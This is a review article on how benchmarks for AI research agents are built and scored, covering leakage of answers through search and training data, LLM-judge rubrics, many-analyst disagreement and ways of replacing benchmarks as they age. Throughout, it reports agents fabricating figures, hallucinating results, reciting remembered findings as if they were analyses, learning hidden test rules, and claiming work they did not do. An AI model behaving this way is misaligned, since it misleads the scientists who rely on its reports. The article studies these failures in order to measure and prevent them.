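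The findings stay outside the agent's working environment. The audit includes papers the agent cited from memory, so it could also expose some contamination from training. An agent that cites a September paper without searching for it must have learned of it earlier.

Agents made 17,429 tool calls, and none of the 8,071 records returned had a date after the cutoff. This shows that the date limits worked as designed, but the count relies on the dates being right. If every source the tools consult gives a September paper the default date of 1 January, the paper passes both checks and isn't counted as dated after the cutoff. The blocklist would still stop the source paper, but not a misdated commentary on it.

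Even a correct date can mislead, because a trial registry entry keeps its original date when researchers later add results, and the summary of an archived dataset may already contain the study's conclusion. Data hosts leave another gap, because statistical agencies often publish reports on the same sites as their data. Li and colleagues warn in their screening prompt that such reports, including briefs from the US National Center for Health Statistics, may print the figure a question is about. An agent's code could reach one of these reports without any dated record passing through the search tools, and if the page had no identifier, the audit could not look it up either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their date and host restrictions do not guarantee that every accessible source is free of answers.

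### What each restriction costs

Each restriction takes away something that a researcher would normally have.

| Restriction | What can still get through | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | Recall and informed guesses | Codebooks, earlier studies, software documentation |
| Blocking named papers and sites | Copies, summaries and news on other sites | Little, unless the block is broad |
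| Date limit | Undated, misdated or later edited pages | Recent methods and corrections |
| Permitted hosts only | Reports on the data hosts | Other copies of the data, technical forums |
| Audit after the run | Anything without an identifier | Nothing |

In Han and colleagues' experiments, removing search entirely cut Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam to roughly a third. When they limited search to pages from before the test's release, the score fell between the scores with full search and with none. Much of the benefit of search therefore came from older pages that could not have contained the test. The comparison is imperfect because Perplexity's date filter relies on page metadata and can let undated pages through.

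NatureBench and ReplicationBench can run without web access because they supply everything a task needs. A benchmark that tests whether an agent can find the right data and understand it has to allow web access, because without search it would no longer measure that ability.

A date limit on searches restricts an agent least when the source paper is new. With a paper from August 2026, the agent loses access to a few months of literature, whereas with one from 2021 it would lose five years of methods and software, many of which the model would still know about from training. Using recent source papers therefore makes search restrictions more realistic and also makes the model less likely to recall the published answer.

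Testers can apply these controls only to tools they run themselves. Some commercial agents have built-in search that testers can't replace, so Jung and colleagues had to use Perplexity's own filters as a best effort. Gemini Deep Research shows the pages it visited but little about how it searched. An audit of such a product can find some leaks, but finding none is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for an agent whose every call is logged.

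### Identifying details in the data

Blocking a paper is easier if the agent does not know which paper to look for, but the agent can often work this out from the dataset. An accession number, the code that an archive assigns to a deposited dataset, leads to a record that usually links to the article. File names may include an author's surname, and a single-cell file's metadata can include the study's title and citation. The agent may also be able to identify the paper from labels in the data. For example, Kedlian and colleagues defined one group of muscle nuclei by the gene OTUD1, and a search for that gene with "ageing muscle" would probably find their paper.

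Before the test, a builder can remove much of the information that identifies the source paper. The builder first renames the files and replaces accession numbers, donor codes and sample codes with arbitrary ones, keeping the key private. The builder then deletes descriptive metadata and any columns the question does not require, and replaces names coined in the paper with standard ones. The builder needs to rerun the validation code on the cleaned files, since a changed label can break the analysis or alter the result. Finally, an agent with unrestricted search can try to name the source paper from the cleaned files and the question, much as Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to name anonymised social-science papers.

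Some identifying details have to stay. The cytokine question depends on the paper's cell-type labels, and grouping the cells differently could change the answer. The muscle atlas can also be identified by searching for its exact counts of cells and nuclei. Removing a random tenth of the cells would hide the totals, but the builder would have to check that the finding still holds. Removing identifying details also makes the task less realistic, since a laboratory knows where its data came from and how the samples were handled.

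BioStudyBench mostly avoids the problem by drawing on datasets that many researchers use. Eight of its 25 tasks use the US survey NHANES, as did 462 of the 2,131 candidate papers from a single three-month period. Naming the survey therefore reveals little about which paper a question came from. Most of HeurekaBench's datasets belong to the source papers, so naming one nearly identifies the article.

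The question itself can still lead an agent to the source paper. Li and colleagues' prompt for writing questions forbids the paper's title, its numbers, words that reveal the direction of the effect, and any mention of the subgroup in which the effect appeared. Jung and colleagues' prompt calls for a "Google-proof" question that also preserves the population, treatment, comparison and outcome. These aims conflict because a person would type those four details into a search engine to find the review. The source of a question about the side effects of one new drug is also easy to find, as only a few papers may cover the topic. Making such a question vaguer would make the right answer less certain, so the builder has to keep the details and rely on the blocklist.

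## Scoring answers against a published finding

An agent without access to the source paper may still answer without analysing the data. If a grader checks only whether the conclusion matches the paper, a correct guess scores as well as a good analysis. A benchmark builder can require evidence from the dataset, but must still decide how to score a competent analysis that gives a different result from the paper's.

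### HeurekaBench's rubric

Panigrahi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the LLM judge for HeurekaBench's open-ended questions. Its prompt contains the agent's final answer and the reference answer, but not the question, the dataset or the agent's code. The judge splits the reference answer into atomic facts, the smallest claims that someone could check separately, and gives each fact one of four labels:

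- **Present:** the answer contains the fact and ties it to the dataset with a number, a statistic or an identifier such as a cluster name.
- **Partial:** the answer contains the fact but supports it only with general biology, a list of plausible candidates or hedged wording such as "likely".
- **Missing:** the answer does not mention the fact.
- **Incorrect:** the answer gets the fact wrong or contradicts the reference answer.

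The judge then turns the labels into a whole number from 1 to 5.

| Score | What the judge must find |
|---|---|
| 5 | All facts present and no contradictions |
| 4 | Most or all facts present, some possibly missing, none incorrect |
| 3 | Some facts present, others partial or missing, minor contradictions allowed |
| 2 | No facts present, some partial |
| 1 | All facts missing, most incorrect, or major contradictions; also any answer that reports being unable to answer |

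Additional findings do not change the score unless they contradict the reference answer.

To favour analysis, the rubric caps an answer without dataset evidence at 2. But the instructions to the agent ask for a fact-based summary of results from the data, without mentioning figures or identifiers. An agent could therefore do a sound analysis, summarise it in words and get the same score of 2 as an agent that remembered the paper.

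The rule on hedging can also penalise honest caution. The reference answer to the cytokine question describes only "a trend" in arterial endothelial cells, and an analyst who found a weak effect there would naturally write that IL6 "seems" higher. But the judge's instructions list "seems" among the words that reduce a fact's score to partial.

### Grading answers to the muscle question

Suppose an agent answers the cytokine question from memory: "Aged muscle is more inflamed. IL6 typically rises in smooth muscle cells, pericytes and fibroblasts, and fibroblasts make less IGF1."

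A second agent analyses the data and answers: "IL6 was higher in older donors in smooth muscle cells (log2 fold change 0.9, adjusted p = 0.004), pericytes (0.7, p = 0.01) and fibroblasts (0.6, p = 0.02). IGF1 was lower in fibroblasts (−0.5, p = 0.01). CCL2 also rose in several cell types." The fold change measures how much a gene's activity differs between the groups, and the p-value measures how easily chance could produce such a difference.

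A third agent remembers the whole reference answer and makes up a fold change and a p-value for every cell type. All three answers and their figures are hypothetical. The table applies the rubric to them, with the reference answer split into six facts.

| Fact in the reference answer | Recalled, no figures | From the data | Recalled, invented figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL6 rises in smooth muscle cells | Partial | Present | Present |
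| IL6 rises in pericytes | Partial | Present | Present |
| IL6 tends to rise in arterial endothelial cells | Missing | Missing | Present |
| IL6 rises in tenocytes | Missing | Missing | Present |
| IL6 rises in fibroblasts | Partial | Present | Present |
| IGF1 falls in fibroblasts | Partial | Present | Present |
| **Score** | **2** | **4** | **5** |

The rubric separates the first two answers as intended. The second answer could also get a 3, because the descriptions of 3 and 4 both fit an answer with four facts present and two missing. If the judge had split the reference answer into only two facts, one for each gene, it might have given the second answer a 5.

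The fabricated answer gets the highest score. The judge cannot check its figures against the data, and the reference answer contains no figures to compare them with. An honest agent that reported only the rise in CCL2 and the fall in IL10, both in the source paper, would get a 1 because it missed all six facts.

Agents sometimes fabricate results. Panigrahi and colleagues found runs in which an agent answered after an incomplete analysis or none at all, and this happened more often with open models. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a dataset and a hypothesis to test. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely hallucinated results, and others recalled a published finding instead of analysing the data. Nobody has measured how often agents fabricate results on HeurekaBench, so it is unclear how much this raises their scores.

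### Agreement with human experts

Panigrahi and colleagues tested the judge on 25 answers from Biomni running GPT-OSS-120B. They asked 11 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, each with at least a year's experience with single-cell data, to score the same answers against the reference answers. The judge's score was within one point of the experts' median score on 24 of the 25 answers, and within one point of their most common score on 23. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.90 using the median and 0.93 using the most common score.

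The one-point margin is generous for this agent. In one run on the full benchmark, 30 of its 50 answers scored 2 or less, and a judge that gave every answer a 2 would have been within a point on all 30. The correlations are better evidence that the judge ranks answers much as people do.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as alternative judges, also ranked the three best models in the same order as GPT-4o. But the experts, like the judge, were asked to compare answers with reference answers, so the test doesn't show whether the experts or the judge would notice invented figures.

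### Agent scores

The scores below are for models from 2024 and 2025, all running inside Biomni. The open-ended scores are averages of three runs.

| Model | Open-ended questions (1 to 5) | Multiple-choice questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.58 | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 1.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.57 | 42% |
| MedGemma-27B | 1.53 | 20% |
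| Qwen3-32B | 1.47 | 40% |

Even the best average score, 2.58, falls between the scores for an answer with no facts backed by data and an answer with some. Scores also depended on the agent. On 22 questions with smaller datasets, BixBench-Agent scored 2.34, Biomni 2.31 and CellVoyager 2.03, all using Claude Sonnet 4.

Panigrahi and colleagues also added a critic, a language model that reviews the agent's work and suggests changes. When the critic reviewed the finished analysis, GPT-OSS-120B's average rose from 2.08 to 2.40, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking's fell from 1.85 to 1.73. When the critic reviewed the initial plan instead, both models' averages fell. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's gain may come from answers that present their evidence better.

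Newer agents do far better on other single-cell questions. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 on 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, and it got them all right. These questions are easier to answer correctly by guessing than HeurekaBench's, so the two results can't be compared directly to measure progress.

### Changing the data to see whether the answer changes

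Zhang and Li then tested whether such scores come from the data. They altered each question's dataset in three ways. The first shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the labels, which should not affect the answer. The second removed the evidence for the answer, and the third reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. They confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

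Their measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts an answer only if the agent meets three conditions:

1. It answers correctly on the original data.
2. It changes its answer, or reports that the data are insufficient, when the evidence is gone.
3. It switches to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
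|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |
| Biomni (Claude Sonnet 5) | 100% | Not run | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |

In one run, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells, from the data, then asked the agent which gene identifies those cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway because it was the only option left. The answer received full marks under the benchmark's official scoring.

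The multiple-choice format explains some of these failures, since an agent can still eliminate the other options after the evidence is removed. A scientist might also reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, although most agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The strongest sign that prior knowledge caused failures came from ten gene questions in which Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes. Agents then followed the reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent, while accuracy on the original data barely changed.

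This kind of test would catch the fabricated answer to the muscle question. A builder could swap the labels of the young and old donors, reversing every difference between the groups. If an agent still reported a rise in IL6, its answer would not be based on the data, however precise its figures.

### Scoring by rule

BioStudyBench scores answers with a program, so it does not need an LLM judge. The agent fills in a fixed answer form, and its answer passes if the estimate falls inside the paper's confidence interval or, when the finding is only an association, if the direction and significance match. Li and colleagues count runs that time out or give no answer as failures.

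An invented figure is less likely to pass under this rule than under HeurekaBench's rubric, because it has to fall in the right range. The rule can still accept a lucky guess or a flawed analysis that happens to give the right number. Three failed runs are examples of what it rejects.

One task asks what share of non-profit US hospitals' costs goes on administration, and the paper's median is 17.9 per cent. The agent, running GLM 5.3, submitted 20.42 per cent, which it calculated from costs before accounting adjustments. Adjusted costs gave 17.40 per cent, but the agent reported that figure only as a secondary check. According to Li and colleagues, models may choose a different analysis when a paper leaves a choice implicit. The agent may have failed the task because of a choice that the paper did not explain.

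Another task concerns magnesium in the blood and depression. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.92, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.03. The interval includes 1, the value for no link, so the paper found no significant association. GLM 5.3 calculated 0.922, with an interval from 0.828 to 1.025, and correctly concluded the same in its report. But it entered "negative" as the direction on the form because its estimate was below 1, and the program marked it wrong. An LLM judge reading the report would probably have accepted the answer.

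In the third case, GPT-6 Luna could not get the data for a question about the trend in deaths from respiratory disorders after medical procedures. It entered "undetermined" and explained that it could not give an estimate without inventing values. This answer failed, as a wrong guess would have, but a lucky guess would have passed, so the scoring encourages guessing. HeurekaBench's rubric does the same by giving its lowest score to an agent that reports being unable to answer.

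*K-Bench* (2026), which grades agents on real scientific requests, scores honesty separately. An agent that presents placeholder numbers as computed results gets 3 out of 10, and one that systematically fabricates gets 0. A grader needs the agent's code and output to score honesty reliably.

The confidence interval is also an awkward tolerance for scoring an agent's answer, because it describes how much an estimate might vary between different samples of people. If the agent and the paper's authors analyse the same people, their results differ because of choices such as which column to use. The interval tends to narrow as the sample grows, so a reasonable alternative analysis can fail on a large survey and a careless one can pass on a small study.

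### When competent analysts disagree

Reasonable analysis choices can change a result a lot. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. According to *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025), the teams' odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine did not. If a benchmark had used one of the 20 positive results as its reference answer and required a significant result, nine expert teams would have failed.

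*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) extended this to 100 published studies. For each study, at least five analysts re-examined one claim using the original data and whatever method they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original study's conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite.

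Agreement on numbers was much lower. Of the comparable effect sizes, 34 per cent were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57 per cent were within 0.20. Analysts who rated their own expertise higher did not agree with the papers more often. The conclusions of experiments held up better than those of observational studies, in which researchers do not control who receives a treatment. Most public health datasets are observational.

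Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose results they could not reproduce by following the published procedure, so the disagreement arose among findings that had already passed a check similar to HeurekaBench's. Their analysts had the original papers, which may have led some to use the published method, although others may have wanted to find something different. The figures come from social science, so they are only a rough guide to how often a competent agent would be marked wrong in biology.

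Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested the choices of method in ten papers from a management journal and reproduced the original estimates in all ten. AI agents then listed alternative choices for each analysis, rated which were valid, and ran the valid combinations.

One claim kept both its direction and its significance in 78 per cent of valid analyses, the highest share. For two papers, the share was zero. In three papers, the agents rated a choice behind the headline result as invalid. These ratings can be disputed, but all ten papers would have passed a check that only reruns the code.

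### Unreliable source papers

Of the 22 BAISBench questions that Zhang and Li could check with a simple statistic, four had reference answers that the dataset did not support. HeurekaBench's validation by running code should prevent most such errors.

A surge of formulaic papers creates a different problem for benchmarks that rely on recent work and open data. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, looked for papers that used the NHANES survey to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

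Repeated studies are also common. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as another paper, including 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024.

Many of these findings may be due to chance. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked a different factor to depression, and corrected for the number of tests. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant. The papers probably leave out other factors that were tested, so correcting for every test could leave fewer than 13.

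All 13 had p-values of 0.002 or less, and the next smallest was 0.008. The 0.005 threshold that Li and colleagues generally required for their top robustness grade would have kept the same 13.

Some papers also use only part of the available data. Of 14 papers about one marker of inflammation, only four used all the available survey years. Two of the 14 linked the marker to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although suitable data existed for 1999 to 2020. An agent that sensibly used every available year could get a different estimate and fail, so the question has to specify the years, even if the paper gives no good reason for choosing them.

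### Making the score fairer

More specific questions can remove much of the disagreement among agents. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 AI agents analyse the same stock-market data. The middle half of the agents' estimates of the yearly change in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Almost all the variation came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points.

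A benchmark question could have named the unit, but each choice specified in the question is one the agent no longer has to make. A more specific question also does not remove all disagreement. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, and on a question about television news and political views their agents' valid estimates still ranged from negative to positive.

Builders can also drop questions that have no single answer. *AutoSciBench* (2026) describes a check in which an LLM judge reviews three independent attempts at each task and decides whether the question and data support a unique answer. This check separates ambiguous tasks from hard ones, but it would remove many of the open-ended questions that HeurekaBench was designed to include.

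Accepting several answers lets a builder keep more questions in the benchmark. For the hospital task, they could accept 17.4 per cent from an agent that names the adjusted column and 20.4 per cent from one that names the unadjusted column. Tying each value to a stated method is safer than widening the tolerance, which would make guessing easier.

Gao and Xiao's procedure could produce such a list for tens of dollars per paper. But their pilot agents explored fewer options than human analysts do, and different Claude models consistently chose particular measures. Scoring with one model's list could therefore reject a sound choice that a person or another model would make.

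Panigrahi and colleagues suggest giving credit for correct intermediate steps. An earlier benchmark, BLADE, does this by comparing an agent's decisions with those of human annotators. Panigrahi and colleagues object that BLADE does not assess the final interpretation. It could also penalise a sound approach that no annotator had thought of.

Checking that the reported figures came from the agent's own code would address fabrication more directly. Bertran and colleagues had a language model read the full record of each run, including code and output. The model passed 67 per cent of 4,946 runs and rejected the rest for faults such as hallucinated results or estimates of the wrong quantity. Rerunning the submitted code would be a stronger check, and *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) notes that PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning research, already does this.

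Showing a judge the agent's work does not help much if the judge still grades against the paper's answer. When Zhang and Li gave LLM judges a condensed record of each run, the judges usually scored agents that ignored reversed evidence above agents that followed it. Telling the judges to grade whether the answer followed from the data mostly corrected this.

Benchmarks in some fields can avoid published answers. *HEP-Ex-Bench* uses particle physics data with a hidden true value that changes for every test, and it also grades the agent's stated uncertainty and statistical model. This approach works only if the benchmark's builder can set the true value, which is not possible in a study of donated muscle tissue.

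For real data, an expert still has to judge whether an alternative analysis is better than the published one. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), a co-author with medical expertise examined ten cases in which AI analysis seemed to threaten a paper's conclusion. Five came from an agent that tested the effect of changing analytical choices. In two of the five, the alternative was probably less defensible than the original, and the other three only slightly qualified the published conclusions. Changing the reference answers to match the agent's alternatives would probably have made a benchmark less accurate.

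## How such benchmarks expire and are replaced

Source papers age, and a benchmark builder can't fix this the way they can fix an unfair scoring rule. A paper published after every current model's training cutoff will predate the cutoffs of later models, so their training data may include its findings.

### The closing window

This has already happened to sc-HeurekaBench. All its source papers date from 2024 and 2025, before the reported 2026 cutoffs of current leading models.

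*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark of AI research, is ageing in the same way. Its five tasks come from papers that leading machine-learning conferences highlighted in 2025. The agent receives a paper's datasets, scoring scripts and baseline methods, and has to beat the baselines without seeing the paper's own method. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose 2025 papers because these had probably appeared after the training cutoffs of widely used models. An agent running GPT-5 beat the baselines in one of 15 runs. If a model with a 2026 cutoff does far better, part of the improvement could come from training on text about the withheld methods.

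BioStudyBench is still usable, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that its protection against contamination ends once model cutoffs pass September 2026. It will lose that protection gradually. Of the 2,131 papers on their shortlist, 913 first appeared in July, 698 in August and 520 in September. If the 25 tasks follow the same pattern, a model with a cutoff at the end of July could have been trained on the source papers for about 11 tasks, and a model with a cutoff at the end of August for about 19. OpenAI's reported cutoffs moved four months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Two more moves of that size would take them past September.

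A benchmark's expiry depends partly on the model being tested. A model whose training data end before July 2026 can be tested on the BioStudyBench tasks years from now as validly as today, provided its developer has not updated it.

A benchmark can also become too easy without contamination. Three models already pass more than 93 per cent of BioStudyBench's tasks, so even a perfect model would beat each of them by fewer than two tasks.

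### Released questions in training data

Builders usually release their benchmarks so that other people can use and check them. Panigrahi and colleagues, for example, put the sc-HeurekaBench questions online with the code for running and scoring agents. A released benchmark can contaminate training data more directly than the source papers can, because it pairs each exact question with its reference answer, while a paper mentions the finding among many others.

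*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measures this kind of leakage in 20 widely used benchmarks. The researchers gave four base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained, some solved examples and one test question, then switched off the settings that normally end the output. Base models tend to continue the pattern, so after answering they write more questions and answers. The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if a model wrote out the complete question, any options and the reference answer, and none of this was in the prompt. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing.

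Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 per cent of the items in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It even copied the misspelling "examble" from one reference item. It also reproduced 85.4 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 34.6 per cent of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong.

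| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the adjustment for leaked items, ERNIE drops from first place to last, and its HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66. That score must understate its ability, because a model could have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. However, the method also misses items that a model has learned but does not recite.

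None of the 20 benchmarks comes from recent research papers. Most are several years old and have had time to spread across the web, while few sites are likely to carry copies of sc-HeurekaBench's 100 questions. In the Hubble experiment, a single planted copy of a question hardly raised accuracy, so a little-used benchmark may leak with little effect unless a developer deliberately trains on it. Age and popularity do not reliably predict leakage either, since none of the four models reproduced any item from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

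The same researchers found signs of leakage in agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks an agent's work with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying each voice's range. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are textbook material, so this could be an informed guess, but the overall pattern is harder to explain that way. A judge model found unstated test rules in K3.1 Pro's work on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A co-scientist that had learned a benchmark's marking scheme could similarly carry out the checks that earn marks without working out why they matter.

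### Training on tasks made from papers

Developers can also train models on similar tasks without using any test questions. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to its scores on tasks, needs many problems that a program can grade. A pipeline that turns papers into questions with known answers could supply them.

Some benchmark builders have training in mind. Garikaparthi and colleagues record every action an agent takes and every output it receives, partly so that the logs can become training data. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest post-training models specifically to work as co-scientists.

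Such training could make a model better at analysing data, in which case it would deserve a higher score. It could also teach habits that a particular format rewards, such as attaching a number to every claim. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls training towards a benchmark without using its test items "benchmaxxing". The researchers looked for it by running two agents on 89 familiar coding tasks and on slightly altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

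Training tasks may also come from the same papers as the test. Few papers have open data and working code, so separate teams often choose the same ones. BAISBench and scBench-Long, for example, both use an atlas of COVID-19 lungs. If a developer made a training task from a test's source paper, the model would learn the paper's finding, and this might not be apparent from the model's reported cutoff. Developers could help by publishing a list of the papers they used to make training tasks.

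### Building a new set from newer papers

The obvious remedy is to rebuild the benchmark from newer papers. Li and colleagues say their pipeline can collect new post-cutoff papers for each generation of models. Language models do most of the screening, but people still have to check what passes. Three months of publications yielded only 25 tasks, so a larger set would need papers from a longer period, and its oldest tasks would expire sooner.

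Panigrahi and colleagues also propose updating sc-HeurekaBench continuously with new publications. Their method takes more human time, because reviewers have to check every candidate finding against the data and most candidates fail. Extending the method to another science would require reviewers from that field.

### Letting agents write the tasks

*AutoSciBench* describes a way to make new tasks without waiting for new papers. An agent writes a concept specifying a scientific domain, a type of data and the operations the task should require. It then plans the question, data and answer in more detail and builds the task. A model attempts the task several times, and a judge looks for shortcuts in those attempts. The agent revises the task in response, for up to ten rounds, and the lessons inform later concepts.

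One task was to work out how many original molecules a sequencing experiment had captured. Each molecule carried a short genetic barcode, so in the first version an agent only had to count the different barcodes. The revised version added sequencing errors, which made one molecule appear under several barcodes. In all three attempts, the agent counted the faulty barcodes as separate molecules and got the wrong answer.

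The agent that builds the task obtains or constructs the data and calculates the answer, so the answer need not be a published finding that another agent could recall. But the task then tests whether that other agent can recover an answer the builder planted or computed, which is a narrower skill than drawing a conclusion from a real experiment.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to generate 50 tasks each in three fields, and tested ten models. In computational biology, the models averaged 79.8 per cent on an existing human-made benchmark and 57.4 per cent on Opus 4.8's tasks. In materials science, the averages were 95.7 and 70.2 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks were easier than Opus 4.8's, with averages of 74.1 and 77.6 per cent in the same two fields.

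Newer models quickly regained much of the drop in scores. On Opus 4.8's tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 81.8 per cent across the three fields, compared with 62.3 for Opus 4.8 itself. On GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.0, compared with 78.9 for Sol.

The method exaggerates progress from one model generation to the next because it revises tasks until the model that generated them fails. Opus 4.8 scored 20 points higher on Sol's tasks than on its own, while the ten models together scored only 9 points higher on Sol's. Some of Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 therefore comes from tasks that the pipeline targeted at Opus 4.8's weaknesses.

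The two models that generated the tasks also rated their quality, and on average they rated their tasks higher than the human-made ones. In materials science, however, they rated the human-made questions higher for having a clear, checkable answer, at 4.76 out of 5 compared with 3.49 for Opus 4.8's tasks and 3.93 for Sol's. Some of the generated tasks' extra difficulty in that field may therefore come from ambiguity.

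### Keeping the questions private

A builder could also keep the questions and answers secret, run the tests and publish only the scores. This prevents copies from spreading across the web, but it does not stop a model from learning the findings from the source papers. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Zhang and Li could find unsupported answers in BAISBench only because the questions were public.

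Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer's computers, and the developer could keep them and later train on them. One compromise is to keep each version private while it is in use and release it when its replacement is ready. Outsiders can then check the old questions, which by that point have lost most of their value as a test of new models.

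### Testing on unpublished findings

An AI agent cannot recall an unpublished finding from a paper or find it through a search engine. The best-known test using unpublished findings involves Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses and research plans instead of analysing a dataset. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a group of agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament.

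The test came from José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London. They study pieces of bacterial DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Each has a shell containing DNA and a tail that attaches to a particular kind of bacterium. A cf-PICI builds its own shell but needs a tail from a phage. One kind of phage can infect only a narrow range of bacteria, so the team had wondered why the same cf-PICIs turn up in many species. They found that the shells can attach to tails from different phages.

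According to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, an Imperial team realised that checking new ideas from Google's AI co-scientist might take years, so they asked it a question that their own experiments had already answered. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* adds that the result took two days and that the team had not published or shared its hypothesis.

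New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* complicates this account. In 2023 the team had published a paper on how this family of elements steals phage tails, and the system received it. At the time, the researchers believed a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside cells. Penadés told the magazine, "Everything was already published, but in different bits".

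The system therefore only had to extend a known mechanism, tail-stealing, to explain a known puzzle, without assuming the limit that the researchers had placed on the mechanism. New Scientist suggests that the system may simply have missed that limit.

The task was still harder than looking up an answer. Penadés said that the other AI systems his team tried did not find the answer, and that some failed even with the paper describing it. An informed guess is a respectable result for a system meant to propose hypotheses, but the test cannot show how much the system added to the 2023 paper. Running the test again without that paper would have helped. A single question also cannot show how often the system succeeds, and the team already knew the answer when it chose the question.

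*Kosmos* (2025) extends the idea to a system that analyses data. The paper presents seven discoveries. Two reproduce findings that were unpublished or had appeared after the models' training cutoffs, and the system did not open those findings during the run. These two successes do not show how often the system would fail.

Unpublished findings are hard to collect in large numbers. A laboratory has to share its data and conclusion with the testers before publication, when outside reviewers may not have checked either. The answer to a benchmark question also becomes public as soon as the paper comes out. Penadés's team put its findings online, so a later model could have had access to them.

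### Setting problems that nobody has solved

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids published answers by setting open problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, contributed 15 research directions that follow from existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. An agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a description of the work, and must write a follow-up paper. It can use the internet freely because the scientists know of no published solution.

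Because there is no reference answer, the scientists specify what a successful paper must show. One set of criteria covers the scientific target and the required files, and the other covers honesty, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the run records. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, checks each criterion.

None of the 135 papers from nine agents met every criterion, and 114 failed the honesty check. The most common faults were mismatches between paper and code, numbers that contradicted the evidence, and claims about work the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the honesty check on 11 of 15 papers, but it was also the judge, which may have helped it.

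The score is zero partly because a paper fails if it misses a single item. In 128 cases the agent had not supplied adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments. Only 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Some of those targets may also be unreachable, since an open problem may not have the solution a scientist hopes for. The criteria can expose careless or dishonest work but cannot establish that a new scientific claim is true.

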